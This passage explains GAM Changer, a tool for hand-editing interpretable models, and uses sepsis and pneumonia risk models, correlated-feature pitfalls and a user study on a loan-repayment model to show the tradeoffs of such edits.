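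A doctor on the team used the editing tool on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors delay treatment while they wait for fever drugs to work. The team flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. They also raised the curve for very low blood pressure, where many readings are probably errors, because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues might edit in the opposite direction.

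The team also edited the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, drew a straight line through the jump at age 86, and raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had fallen to that of people about 30 years younger. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients used to check the model and changed two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

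An edit that changes accuracy this little can still affect some groups more than others. GAM Changer therefore compares the affected patients with everyone else on every other feature and lists the features with the largest differences first. Sex was near the top because women live longer and so make up more of the very old. As a result, an edit to the age curve changed the predictions for women more than those for men. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so these checks did not measure the edit's effect on new patients.

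When features are correlated, deleting a wrong curve can also make the model less accurate, a problem that an overall check may not reveal. Take x1 and x2 again, with a correlation of 0.95 and an outcome that depends only on x1. A fitted model might be 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, whose extra squared error is again 0.025 because the two mistakes nearly cancel. Suppose an expert who knows that x2 cannot lower the outcome deletes its curve. The model is now 1.5·x1, and the extra error is ten times as large, at 0.25, because the deleted curve had been compensating for the error in the x1 curve.

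Deletion can also remove too little. If many patients have both asthma and chronic lung disease, part of the benefit of intensive care may appear in the graph for lung disease and remain after the asthma graph is deleted. Retraining without asthma would not solve this, because correlated features take over the effects of a missing one. If x1 were removed from the example and the model retrained, x2 would get a weight of 0.95, although x2 has no effect. It is therefore worth looking at the graphs of all closely related features together before editing.

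Wang and colleagues tested the tool with seven data scientists who use GAMs at work, giving each about an hour with a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top score for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another left it alone and wanted to ask a finance expert. The study did not measure whether the edits improved the model.
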